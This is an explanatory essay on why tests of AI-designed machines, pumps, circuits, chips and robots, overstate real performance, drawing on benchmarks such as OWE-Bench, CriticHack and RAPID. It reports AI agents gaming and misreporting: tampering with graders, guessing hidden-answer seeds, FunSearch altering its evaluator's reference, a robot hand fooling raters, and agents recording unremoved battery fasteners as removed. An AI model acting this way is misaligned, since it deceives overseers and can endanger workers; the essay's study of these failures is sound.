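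Both points seem right, but they apply to different machines. Learning from accidents works for pumps and mostly for cars, where each accident does little harm compared with what people learn from it, but it doesn't help with a machine whose first serious accident is a nuclear explosion.

Another commenter argued that the story is about misuse, because the AI did what the user asked and other people built the bombs. That matters for deciding how to train an AI, but it matters less for deciding whether a test was good enough, because the generator passed even though the result would have horrified the people who wanted clean power.

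### How much the gap matters

The argument shows that T and V differ, and the mathematics makes it very likely that some change will raise one and lower the other. But an agent may not find such a change, and if it does, the loss may be small.

A pump cannot score well on a physical test without moving water, as long as the instruments measure correctly. By contrast, the model that METR caught replacing a checking function could score well without doing its task. Because a correctly measured physical test rules out designs that do nothing, its score tracks a design's value more closely than the scores of many software tests do.

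Some software checks are better verifiers than a physical test. A proof checker's score tracks whether a proof is correct more closely than efficiency measured on any test bench tracks whether a buyer will be satisfied. A physical test plan also allows far fewer trials than a software one, so it leaves a great deal untested.

Whether the remaining gap matters depends partly on what the buyer would have had otherwise. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of hackability based on this comparison. It starts with a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. The proxy is hackable only if the policy with the highest proxy score does worse than the baseline on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than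 the one by Skalse and colleagues.

If the buyer's old pump is the baseline and A and B are the only new designs, the test is not hackable under this definition, because pump A wins it and saves about 2,120 kWh a year compared with the old pump. Pump B would have saved about 3,130 kWh. By relying on the incomplete test, the buyer therefore gets about two-thirds of the possible saving, which most buyers would accept if a better test cost much more.

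Harder search could change that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a score as the goal plus an error and considers only the very highest scores. It finds only a very weak Goodhart effect if the errors follow a normal distribution, where huge errors are extremely rare. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, the effect becomes strong, and among the top scores a higher score tends to mean a worse result.

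*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) lets the error depend on the goal. With normal distributions, the goal keeps improving as the score rises, provided the goal varies more than the error. In one heavy-tailed example, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the score rises.

Physical limits probably help, because they make some large errors obvious. No pump can be more than 100% efficient, so an engineer who sees a reading of 110% will suspect the flow meter. But those limits apply only to what the bench measures, so they don't limit the harm from something the test ignores, like a bomb in the fusion example.

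There is some evidence that search finds these gaps in software. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Optimisation sometimes improved the true reward at first and then made it collapse while the proxy kept rising, so early success is not a reliable sign that a proxy is safe. These experiments did not involve physical machines. An agent that can afford only 20 prototypes cannot search nearly as hard as one that runs a simulator all night, which should limit the damage from an incomplete test, at least while prototypes remain expensive.

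### Iteration works by degrees

Several commenters objected to Wentworth's division between cases where iteration works and cases where it fails. One argued that a technique can fix some problems and hide others, so the useful question is how far it gets before it stops helping. Another noted that fields differ in how quickly they get good feedback, and that people can often restate a hard problem to allow more trials. Wentworth replied that iteration will almost certainly fail for very powerful AI, and that it is unlikely to fall only slightly short.

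For machines, the commenters seem to have the stronger argument. The endoscope controller and RoboBuilder's simulator both started out poor, and repeated physical trials made them much better, though not perfect. A third commenter pointed out that the important question is whether a failure is irreversible, and Wentworth agreed. When a robot falls off a ramp, its builders lose an afternoon, so they can afford to fail dozens of times.

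The argument resumed when Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asked whether many fields make progress despite facing similar problems. Wentworth mostly disagreed in the comments, arguing that people who measure a proxy often misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, and so draw the wrong lesson from the result. In his view, some fields avoid this because enough customers can recognise a bad product and the market corrects what the tests missed, while others make little progress or only appear to.

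The monthly electricity bill lets a buyer compare a new pump with the old one, but not with the other pumps they could have bought. A buyer who switches to pump A will see the bill fall by 11% and probably be pleased, without learning that pump B would have cut it by 16%. Customers are good at noticing when a machine doesn't work, but much worse at noticing when it could have been better. The same problem is central to a long dispute about portable air conditioners.

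## Whether tested conditions stand for untested ones

The buyer who chose pump A made the wrong choice because the bench test left out a single flow rate. When a pump is in use, its speed, water temperature, inlet pressure, grit and supply voltage also vary, and no bench can test every combination.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Together with flow, those make six operating factors. If each has three levels (low, medium and high), there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If each combination takes an hour to test, a bench running day and night would take a month to test one design. Testing nine combinations would cover 1.2% of them. With ten factors there would be 59,049 combinations, which would take almost seven years.

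Engineers shorten the list by assuming that most factors act separately. They can start from normal conditions and change one factor at a time, which takes 13 runs. This fails when two factors cause trouble only in combination, as they can in cavitation. Cavitation happens when the pressure at a pump's inlet falls so low that the water boils. The bubbles collapse where the pressure rises again, and over time they pit the metal. To avoid it, the pressure at the inlet has to exceed the water's boiling pressure by some margin, which engineers express in metres of water:

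available margin = (air pressure − boiling pressure) / (density × g) − height of pump above the water − friction loss in the inlet pipe

Suppose a pump sits 4 m above the water, and its inlet pipe loses 1 m of head to friction at 10 litres a second. The loss grows with the square of the flow, so it is about 2 m at 14 litres a second. The margin the pump needs is an invented figure.

| | 10 litres/s | 14 litres/s |
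|---|---|---|
| Margin the pump needs | 3.0 m | 3.8 m |
| Margin available, water at 20 °C | 5.1 m | 4.1 m |
| Margin available, water at 60 °C | 3.4 m | 2.5 m |

The pump works at a higher flow or with warm water, but it cavitates when the two are combined. A test plan that changes one factor at a time would never include that combination, so the pump would pass.

A better plan includes every pair of levels from different factors at least once. Six factors at three levels have 135 such pairs, and a dozen well-chosen runs can include them all. But there are 540 combinations of three levels, and a dozen runs can include at most 240. Any plan also leaves gaps between the levels. The Georgia agent's first plan for its circuit board had 25 levels of a single factor, frequency, and still missed the notch.

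These numbers overstate the problem for machines that engineers understand well. A pump's efficiency changes smoothly with flow, so a test at 10 litres a second is a good guide to its efficiency at 9. An engineer who knows what causes cavitation will test warm water at high flow first, so the 1.2% that is tested can be well chosen.

Gaps in the tested conditions matter more when an agent designs for the test. A pump's blades suit one flow best, because their angle has to match the incoming water's direction. At other flows, the water strikes the blades at the wrong angle and loses energy in eddies. An agent scored only at 10 litres a second is rewarded for shaping the blades for that flow, even if efficiency drops quickly at higher and lower flows. Human designers respond to the same incentive. When crash tests struck only one side of a car, some carmakers strengthened only that side.

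### Scores on cases the agents could not see

OWE-Bench, published in November 2026, is the most thorough measurement of this effect in AI agents. Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on each of its 26 tasks, 2,912 attempts in total. The agents had between 4 and 18 hours per task. They could develop and test their work on some provided cases, and a separate program then graded the result on hidden ones. A score of 0 means no better than the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best attainable result.

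For 21 of the tasks, the group could score the agents' work on the provided cases by the same rule as on the hidden ones. The deployment gap is how much lower the work scored on the hidden cases, and it averaged 18 points. All 14 models had a gap, which was between 10 and 22 points for 13 of them and 35 points for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon ranked eighth on the hidden cases but would have ranked fifth on the provided ones.

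Five of the tasks concern physical engineering. Their scores, averaged over all the models, were:

| Task | Provided cases | Hidden cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | 27.9 | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| 3D models of parts from scans | 36.3 | 26.0 | 10.3 |
| Electric aircraft | 42.3 | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| 3D models from calibrated drawings | 48.8 | 29.6 | 19.2 |
| 3D models from undimensioned drawings | 40.8 | 21.5 | 19.3 |

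The concrete task has the smallest gap, and it is the only one of the five whose provided cases resemble the hidden ones and come without answers. Agents had to improve a procedure for sizing building frames, and the provided and hidden buildings came from the same range. The largest gap is in a machine-learning task where agents had to find features in vibration data that reveal faulty bearings. The hidden data came from different machines. Every solution scored 100 on the provided data, but the average on the hidden data was 33.

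The 18-point average gap therefore has several causes. The bearing task and one other deliberately provide data from a different domain, and without those two the average gap is 12 points. Hidden cases can also be harder than the provided ones. On the concrete task, Cole and colleagues compared the gap for six models with the gap for the best-known designs for the same buildings. The models' gap was larger by 0.107 on the task's scale from 0 to 1, but about half of that difference was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. Cole and colleagues warn that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting (fitting the provided cases too closely).

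Some of the agents' work clearly overfit, though. Gemini 4 Argon's best program for turning undimensioned drawings into 3D models rebuilt two example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it made a flange's outline too large and scored 0.14 out of 1, and it made a bracket's leaning upright short and straight and scored zero.

The agents were also bad at predicting the gap. When the group gave each model the log of its own run and asked it to predict its hidden score, all 14 models guessed too high, by 21 points on average. They predicted that the hidden score would be only 5.5 points below the provided one. Their 80% confidence ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs.

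An agent learns little about the conditions a test leaves out by running the same test more often. In one experiment, agents got another hour to improve finished work on the concrete task and a software task. Half were also told to compare every change with the original on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing was better. These agents returned the original unchanged in 18% of runs, compared with 3% for the others, but scored no higher. In 80 of the 92 runs where the extra hour made the work worse, the score on the provided cases held steady or rose.

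The provided cases were still useful for choosing between designs. A test can rank designs well even if it overstates how well the best one will work. An agent that makes eight attempts and submits the one that does best on the provided cases gets about half the improvement it would get by choosing with the hidden scores. For physical engineering, the share was 71%.

Cole and colleagues graded every submission by running code, comparing shapes or simulating, without building any of the designs. The physical engineering tasks had a smaller average gap than the software ones, 13 points against 20. One reason may be that programs often fail completely. One software attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases and scored zero on the hidden ones. A pump's performance usually declines gradually as the flow moves away from the tested range, so real machines might have smaller gaps than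 these, but no comparable study has built the designs to check.

### Twelve practice flights

The aircraft task comes closest to designing a machine with a limited test budget. The agent gets a brief, a working starting design, a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code. It can measure parts with simulated bench tools, which also have a budget, and it gets twelve practice flights. It cannot run the simulator that grades the aircraft. The agent has up to eight hours, after which that simulator flies the final design 34 times on three missions, with varying wind, construction faults and mechanism behaviour.

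Only one of the 112 attempts, a design by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the top score. The practice flights differ from the graded ones on purpose, which helps explain the 13-point gap. Practice scores still ranked the aircraft well. Choosing among eight aircraft by practice score gave 83% of the improvement that perfect hindsight would have given.

Running out of practice flights also led some agents to stop. In a follow-up of 144 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 used all twelve flights every time and usually submitted 15 to 20 minutes after the last one, often with hours left. In one run, it explained that further changes would be hard to validate without flights. When told it had sixteen hours instead of eight, it spaced its flights about four times as far apart and scored about 11 points higher. It also worked much longer, so the spacing may not have caused the higher score. An agent with twelve prototypes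 to break would face the same choice between using them early and thinking for longer between tests.

Cheating explains very little of the gap. Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 attempts, then checked by hand every finding they counted. They found 38 attempts (1.3%) in which an agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the engineering. Some agents tried to tamper with the grader, but this never raised a score because the grader used its own clean copy of the checking code. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the random seeds used to generate them. Other agents returned stored copies of public example parts instead of converting the drawings. Eight of the 38 attempts earned some reward, and setting it to zero changed no model's rank.

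The audit counted only clear cases and recorded ambiguous ones separately, so 1.3% is a low estimate of gaming in the broad sense. But even if the figure were much higher, most of the 18 points would still come from agents that did honest work on the cases they had.

### A processor that has never been built

Frostbite, a processor designed by AI agents, shows a similar drop in a commercial project. Its maker is Architect Labs, a start-up that had raised $24 million by June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Architect Labs nabs $24M to speed up chip design projects with AI* (2026). The company compared Frostbite with an existing processor core on 25 workloads, which are programs that stand for the kinds of work a processor does. The agents used ten of them to tune the design, and the company held the other 15 back until the final evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely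 new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* gives the results as multiples of the existing core's performance per watt:

| Workloads | Frostbite's performance per watt |
|---|---|
| 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| 15 held out | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The advantage is 36% smaller on the held-out workloads but still large, so tuning accounts for only part of the design's success. The held-out results range from 1.15 times on a program that computes Fibonacci numbers to 23.12 times on an image-processing operation. Without the highest result, the average is about 3.4 times across the other 14. With so much variation, some of the difference between the two groups may come from which workloads happened to be in each.

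These numbers describe a simulated chip, since nobody has manufactured Frostbite. Architect Labs also says that, for legal reasons, it cannot name the core it used for comparison. The agents tested ideas on a fast model of the chip, whose power estimates were initially off by almost 250% in the worst case. An automatic process then corrected the model until it matched the detailed circuit design to within 5%. But that design is also a simulation, so a manufactured chip could still use more power than either predicts.

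Holding workloads back made the result more informative. If the company had published only the tuning results, buyers would have expected six times the performance per watt. Measurements from a built chip could have been just as misleading if they covered only those ten workloads, even with perfect instruments.

### Circuits that depended on their laboratory

Physical tests have misled automatic designers in the same way since the 1990s. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm designed on a real chip, without a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which has many small cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. The algorithm used a corner of 100 cells, and each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured those cells.

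The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, without a clock or any outside component to time them. For each design, the computer loaded the bits into the chip, played five bursts of each tone and measured the output voltage. The score was the difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Each test took five seconds. With 50 designs in each of 5,000 generations, the computer ran about 250,000 physical tests in two to three weeks. Hardware can therefore sometimes provide enough tests for a long search.

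The final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other, and only 32 of its cells contributed. Some of those cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson fixed them at a constant value. They probably acted on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. An engineer would normally forbid such effects, but the algorithm kept whatever raised the score.

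During the search, the chip's temperature had stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range but made errors outside it. At 43.0 °C, after Thompson put a light bulb next to the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped when it should have stayed high. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes rose when it should have stayed low.

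The circuit also depended on the particular piece of silicon it ran on. When Thompson loaded it into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It also performed worse in later tests on a second chip of the same model. But the loss in the new region was easy to repair. Another design from the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution in that region restored perfect performance.

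Differences between chips of the same model help to explain this. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, onto four FPGAs of the same model in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of almost 6%. Ordinary digital designs tolerate such differences because engineers leave a margin for them. A search that tests on one chip has no information about the others, so it can leave a margin for them only by luck.

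Thompson proposed testing each design simultaneously on about ten chips, so that the search would be no slower. The chips would come from different batches and run at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built equipment for this, which he called the Evolvatron. In the original paper he said that success was not certain, since even ten chips can't cover every combination of conditions.

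A few years later, Paul Layzell evolved circuits to oscillate at 25 kHz, using ten transistors on a purpose-built board. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that 10 of the 20 runs succeeded, reaching the target frequency to within 1%. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them, with the tracks on the board serving as an aerial.

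The scoring rule made this possible. Transistors rarely oscillate when a program connects them at random, so Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, to get the search started. The rule also rewarded a steady frequency, but the equipment measured for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough for that long. The instruments measured a real signal at the output, but it was wrong to assume that the circuit had generated it.

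Other circuits did oscillate but relied on other equipment in the room. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground and failed without it. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

The count of 729 combinations assumes that people know which six factors matter. Nobody would have listed the soldering iron as a factor, but the search could use it because it happened to be in the room.

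These were evolutionary algorithms, which try changes blindly. A language-model agent knows that circuits should work on other people's benches, and people can tell it so, but it is unclear whether that knowledge is enough. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved, and argue that large models can make such exploits worse. These anecdotes are evidence that the problem persists, but they don't measure how common it is.

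### Why the winner disappoints

Even when a test covers the right conditions, the winner's score overstates its quality, as the bracket example showed for equally good designs. When designs differ in quality, the search finds better ones as well as luckier ones, and one can calculate how much of the score is due to luck.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 designs once each. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measurement error is independent and also has a standard deviation of 1. The measured score is the sum of the two:

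score = quality + error

The standard deviation of the score is therefore √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 values from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the top score will be about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of it on average:

expected quality of the winner = 4.6 × 1² / (1² + 1²) = 2.3

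The same calculation gives the results of shorter and longer searches:

| Designs tested | Top score | Winner's expected quality | Quality of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

A longer search still helps because the winner's quality keeps rising, but the exaggeration also rises, from 1.1 to 2.7. With 1,000 designs, the agent also rejects one whose quality is about 3.2, because that design had worse luck.

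In both experiments on FPGAs, a circuit's test score overstated how well it worked. In the first generation of Thompson's search, the top-ranked circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and it ranked first only because of noise. This did no lasting harm because thousands of generations of fresh measurements followed. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator by counting its pulses for one second. Their best circuit reached the maximum score, but when they kept measuring it, its frequency was as much as 100 Hz above or below the target.

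### Using the same rig again

Reusing one test rig makes the problem worse if the rig's error depends on the design, as when a clamp happens to support one shape of bracket. The 1,000 designs in the calculation were independent, but an agent makes small changes to designs that scored well. If the clamp helped the last design, the next can depend on it slightly more.

Suppose small changes to a design affect its true quality and the test rig's error equally strongly but independently. If an agent always changes the design in the direction that raises the score fastest, about half of each gain will come from error. Once the design approaches a physical limit, such as the highest efficiency a pump can have, real improvements become hard to find and most of the remaining gains can come from error.

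Held-out conditions stop being an independent test for a similar reason. If people use the held-out results to send the agent back for improvements, or to choose between finished designs, those conditions become part of development. DrEureka chose among 16 settings on the real track, which made the track part of development too.

The right retest depends on the source of the error. In the example the error is random, so measuring the winner again on the same rig would bring its score down from 4.6 to about 2.3. An error caused by the rig, like the clamp's, shows up only on a different rig. Only a test under new operating conditions can show whether the design was tuned to the old ones.

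Retesting only the winner corrects the estimate of its quality, but better designs have already been eliminated. Retesting several finalists also improves the choice of design. In the example with 1,000 designs and random error, an agent could retest the ten highest scorers accurately and keep the best. That design's expected quality would be about 3.0, close to the 3.2 of the best design overall, and only 1% of the designs would need a second round of tests.

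OWE-Bench has some evidence on this, again from simulation. Cole and colleagues flew each aircraft design on 170 new flights. The aircraft that had done best on the practice conditions beat a randomly chosen one by 0.167 on the task's 0-to-1 scale, which was most of the 0.200 advantage seen on the original hidden flights.

On 16 new concrete buildings, the procedures that had done best on the provided cases beat even those that had scored highest on the original hidden cases, by 0.030. Those highest scores on the hidden cases were partly luck, so a hidden test also needs repeating if people use it to choose a winner.

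The circuits that needed a soldering iron would have passed every repeat test in that laboratory as long as the iron stayed plugged in, even under new conditions drawn from the same list of factors. Testing them in another building would have exposed the problem at once, even if nobody there knew what to look for.

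## Whether the measurement can be fooled or tampered with

The circuits that stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron did produce the signals that the instruments recorded. A design can also score well because a reading is wrong.

On the bench that tests the water pump, this could happen in three ways, all with the same result. The pump delivers 10 litres a second and is 75.5% efficient. If the calculation uses a flow that is 3% too high, the bench reports 77.7%:

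efficiency = (1,000 × 9.81 × 0.0103 × 20) / 2,600 = 77.7%

| Cause | Example | What the agent must control |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument is wrong and the design follows it | The meter reads 3% high for every pump | Only the design |
| The design disturbs the instrument | This pump's swirling flow makes the meter read 3% high | Only the design |
| The agent alters the data or the calculation | The test program uses a flow 3% above the meter's reading | The data path |

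The data path includes the cables, files and programs between the sensor and the verdict. Keeping an agent away from it prevents tampering, but a faulty meter or swirling water can still make the reading wrong.

### A faulty instrument and a mirror that matched it

A meter that reads 3% high for every pump does little harm to a search for the best pump, because it raises all the scores by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. However, a buyer who requires 77% efficiency may accept a pump that falls short. A constant error does more damage when the goal is to match a target, because the agent then adjusts the design until the reading matches the target, and the true value misses it.

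This happened to the 2.4-metre main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, which human engineers made around 1980. The company Perkin-Elmer shaped it with a computer-controlled polishing machine and checked it with a null corrector, an optical device that produces a pattern of straight lines when a mirror has the right shape. Wherever the lines bent, the company polished a little more and measured again.

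The null corrector was faulty. Technicians had positioned one of its lenses by aiming light at the end of a measuring rod. The light reflected instead off a cap covering the end, at a spot where the dark coating had worn away, and the lens ended up 1.3 mm out of place. Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror until the lines were straight. The mirror matched the faulty device extremely well, but its edge was about 2 micrometres too flat, which was enough to blur the telescope's images.

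Two other optical devices had shown the error in the Hubble telescope's mirror before launch. One was a simpler null corrector, and the other was used to check the main null corrector. Perkin-Elmer's staff believed that both were less accurate than the main corrector, so they blamed them for the disagreement. NASA's board of investigation, chaired by Lew Allen, reported this in November 1990.

Nobody altered any data, and the polishing machine had no goal of its own. An agent that revised a design using the same device's measurements would have produced the same mirror, probably faster. A second instrument would have prevented the mistake only if people had trusted it over the first.

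An AI agent made a similar mistake in simulation, with a check it had written itself. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write programs for robots and improve them with practice. In one mode, the agent got no instructions and no judge, so it had to write its own check for whether the robot had succeeded. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for whether an object was in the right place and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of these were failures, and in all three nothing had moved, so the check had never been tested on an object that had moved to the wrong place.

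The check declared success in 699 simulated attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. The robot stopped trying whenever the check declared success, so 637 attempts ended without another grasp. The agent also saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run scored 4.6% overall, while two runs with the same set-up but without that check scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

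The same study includes five tasks on a real two-armed robot, where an evaluator outside the agent judged each attempt from before-and-after photographs. The agents still influenced the result, because they had to reset the scene between attempts. Practice on most tasks could end after ten successes in a row, and six practice runs reached that point. A person then set up ten new scenes for each of the resulting programs. Only one program succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on just four. The evaluator may have judged every practice attempt correctly, but most of those attempts were easy. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, 10 of Opus's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 starts that a person set up.

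### Designs that disturb the instrument

A pump that swirls the water leaving it is harder to guard against, because the flow meter reads other pumps correctly. Many test benches measure flow with a turbine meter, a small rotor that turns as water passes through it. If the water arrives already spinning in the rotor's direction, the rotor turns faster and the meter reads too high. Engineers usually put a long straight pipe or a flow straightener in front of the meter to reduce the swirl, but they choose these for ordinary pumps. An agent that tries thousands of shapes could find one that produces more swirl than they can remove.

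Swirl also wastes energy, so the winning pump may be less efficient than the one it beats. If swirl makes the meter read 3% high, any swirling pump with a true efficiency above 73.3% scores higher than the ordinary pump at 75.5%. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know the meter exists.

Repeating the test on the same bench would not reveal the error, as with the clamp that supported one shape of bracket. Collecting the water in a tank and weighing it would reveal the error, because after a minute the meter would read 618 litres but the tank would have gained only 600 kg.

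Real hardware provides some evidence that a design can fool a test without access to the test's data. Some evolved circuits used an oscilloscope as a path to ground, which made the measuring instrument part of the design. Companies have also sold products that recognise a test and behave differently during it.

In a well-known machine-learning example from 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the goal. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. People saw the scene from only one angle and could not judge depth. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made distances easier to judge.

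The learner had no access to the recordings or to the people's answers, and nothing suggests that it had any concept of deceiving them. People preferred clips that looked like grasping, and hovering in the right place was easier to learn than grasping, so training alone was enough to produce behavior that fooled the people watching the clips.

But an agent can find a strange solution on real hardware without fooling an instrument. Dharna and colleagues also describe a learned controller for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets for fusion research. Physicists were amazed when the controller held the plasma steady for two seconds. It used coils intended for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The measurement was correct because the plasma was stable, but the controller faced no penalty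 for straining the machine. The team solved the problem by removing the controller's access to those coils.

### A physical outcome still needs a judge

A flow meter reading can go straight into a formula, but many physical results need someone to interpret them, as the RoboBuilder researchers did with their films. Li and colleagues distinguish six ways to judge programs that act on the physical world, including human judgment, formal checks, rules applied to a simulator's state and models trained to recognise success.

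Judges also need a rule for when to decide. The simulated benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited end an attempt as soon as their success condition is met, so a robot can pass by moving an object through the right position without leaving it there. A pump bench that recorded a pass as soon as the pressure reached its target would have the same weakness.

Watching videos takes time, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to do it. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 of these models could judge whether a robot had done what it was instructed to do. The test used 2,197 recorded attempts by robots to handle objects, drawn from 14 collections. Twelve of the collections came from real robots and two from simulators.

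The group measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises. Guessing gives 0.50. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones.

The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two parts had made contact, as when a peg stops just short of the bottom of its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on recordings of real assembly work. The model whose reasoning the group examined tended to judge an attempt successful when the evidence was unclear. Cropping the picture to the important region improved results by about two points.

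Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and the group did not test the strongest models available by autumn 2026, which may do better. The models were also given only pictures, although some of the recordings included force or sound measurements. If a machine's success depends on a tight joint, a force sensor would probably help more than a better model.

A pass from a judge like this is less reliable when most designs fail. Suppose an agent submits 100 designs, of which 10 work, and the judge correctly classifies 77% of the working designs and 77% of the failures. It passes about 8 working designs and 21 failed ones, so almost three-quarters of the designs that pass don't work. An agent that keeps submitting designs until one passes will usually end up with one that doesn't work.

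These calculations assume that the agent doesn't adapt to the judge. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores attempts from camera images. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they based the reward on the simulator's record of which drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

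The group then ran the controllers on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Controller on the real arm | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained in simulation on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained in simulation on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The arm physically opened the wrong drawers, so building and running the machine did not remove the error. The researchers found it only because they checked which drawer had opened. If they had used Robometer to score the real trials too, many trials in which the arm opened the wrong drawer would probably have received high scores.

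Two common checks on a reward model would have missed the problem. One is whether task success rises during training, and it did. The other is whether the model can tell successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

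Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far a controller can move from its original behaviour. Each kind of outcome becomes more or less common according to its score:

new share ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

A smaller β allows larger changes. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% fail in other ways, and the judge gives these outcomes invented scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20. If β is 0.5, the shares become about 34%, 25% and 41%. Wrong drawers become more common along with successes, even though they score slightly lower, because both score much higher than the other failures.

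The formula can also be used to check for problems before training begins. In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack one cube while ignoring a decoy. The group predicted which of three arrangements of the objects would go wrong. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%. This suggests that people can sometimes find out what a judge will wrongly reward before an agent exploits it, provided they can already recognise the mistake.

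In these experiments, the arm changed only its own movements. It could not edit Robometer's scores and didn't need to.

### When the agent writes the record

An agent with access to the data path can produce a good result without changing the machine or the instrument. It may simply record something false, as happened on a real rig for taking apart electric-car batteries.

In *RAPID*, Allen, Conway and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents operate a robot arm with a motorised nut-runner. The agent had to remove the last five of the 68 fasteners on a Hyundai battery's top cover, then mark them as removed in an inventory. In one condition, it had to find the right robot command in a long list of services. In the other, the researchers gave it the removal command as a ready-made tool. They ran 30 trials in each condition, ten with each of three fairly small models.

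The agents failed 13 of the 30 trials in which they had to find the command. In 11 of these, the inventory showed all five fasteners as removed when the robot had removed none or one. In the other two, all five fasteners were out, but the agent had recorded none of them. The agents failed none of the 30 trials with the ready-made tool.

The two unrecorded successes look more like poor bookkeeping than deception, and Allen and colleagues don't suggest that the models intended to mislead anyone. But anyone who judged the work from the inventory would have passed 11 batteries with fasteners still in place. The packs run at up to 800 volts, so a worker who trusted the inventory could be in danger. The physical evidence was easy to check by looking at the cover.

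Agents make false claims of success in other settings too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined thousands of attempts by software agents at customer-service and other computer tasks. Agents claimed success in almost half of their failed attempts in some customer-service settings, but in only 3% in a telecoms setting. *From Language to Action* (2026) reports that in simulated robot tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 judged all its attempts successful, and every other model with any failures also overestimated how well it had done. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that robot studies report how often agents falsely claim to have finished, and never treat an agent's claim to have finished as proof.

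Deliberately altering the check is more serious, and the clear examples come from software. Alex Novikov of Google DeepMind gave Dharna and colleagues a first-hand account of one involving FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator scores them. Novikov said the search found where the evaluator kept its reference answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Like the model that METR caught replacing a checking function, the search raised the score without improving the solution.

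Agents can also misuse data that they can read but not change. Wang and colleagues gave the final grading in simulation to a separate judge that the agents could not alter. The agents still found files describing the objects' exact shapes, which a real robot would not have had. This made the task easier than the researchers intended, though it didn't falsify any verdict.

No agent in these cases altered measurements of a physical machine it had designed. It is unknown whether an agent would do this, although the Georgia agent had the access to do so.

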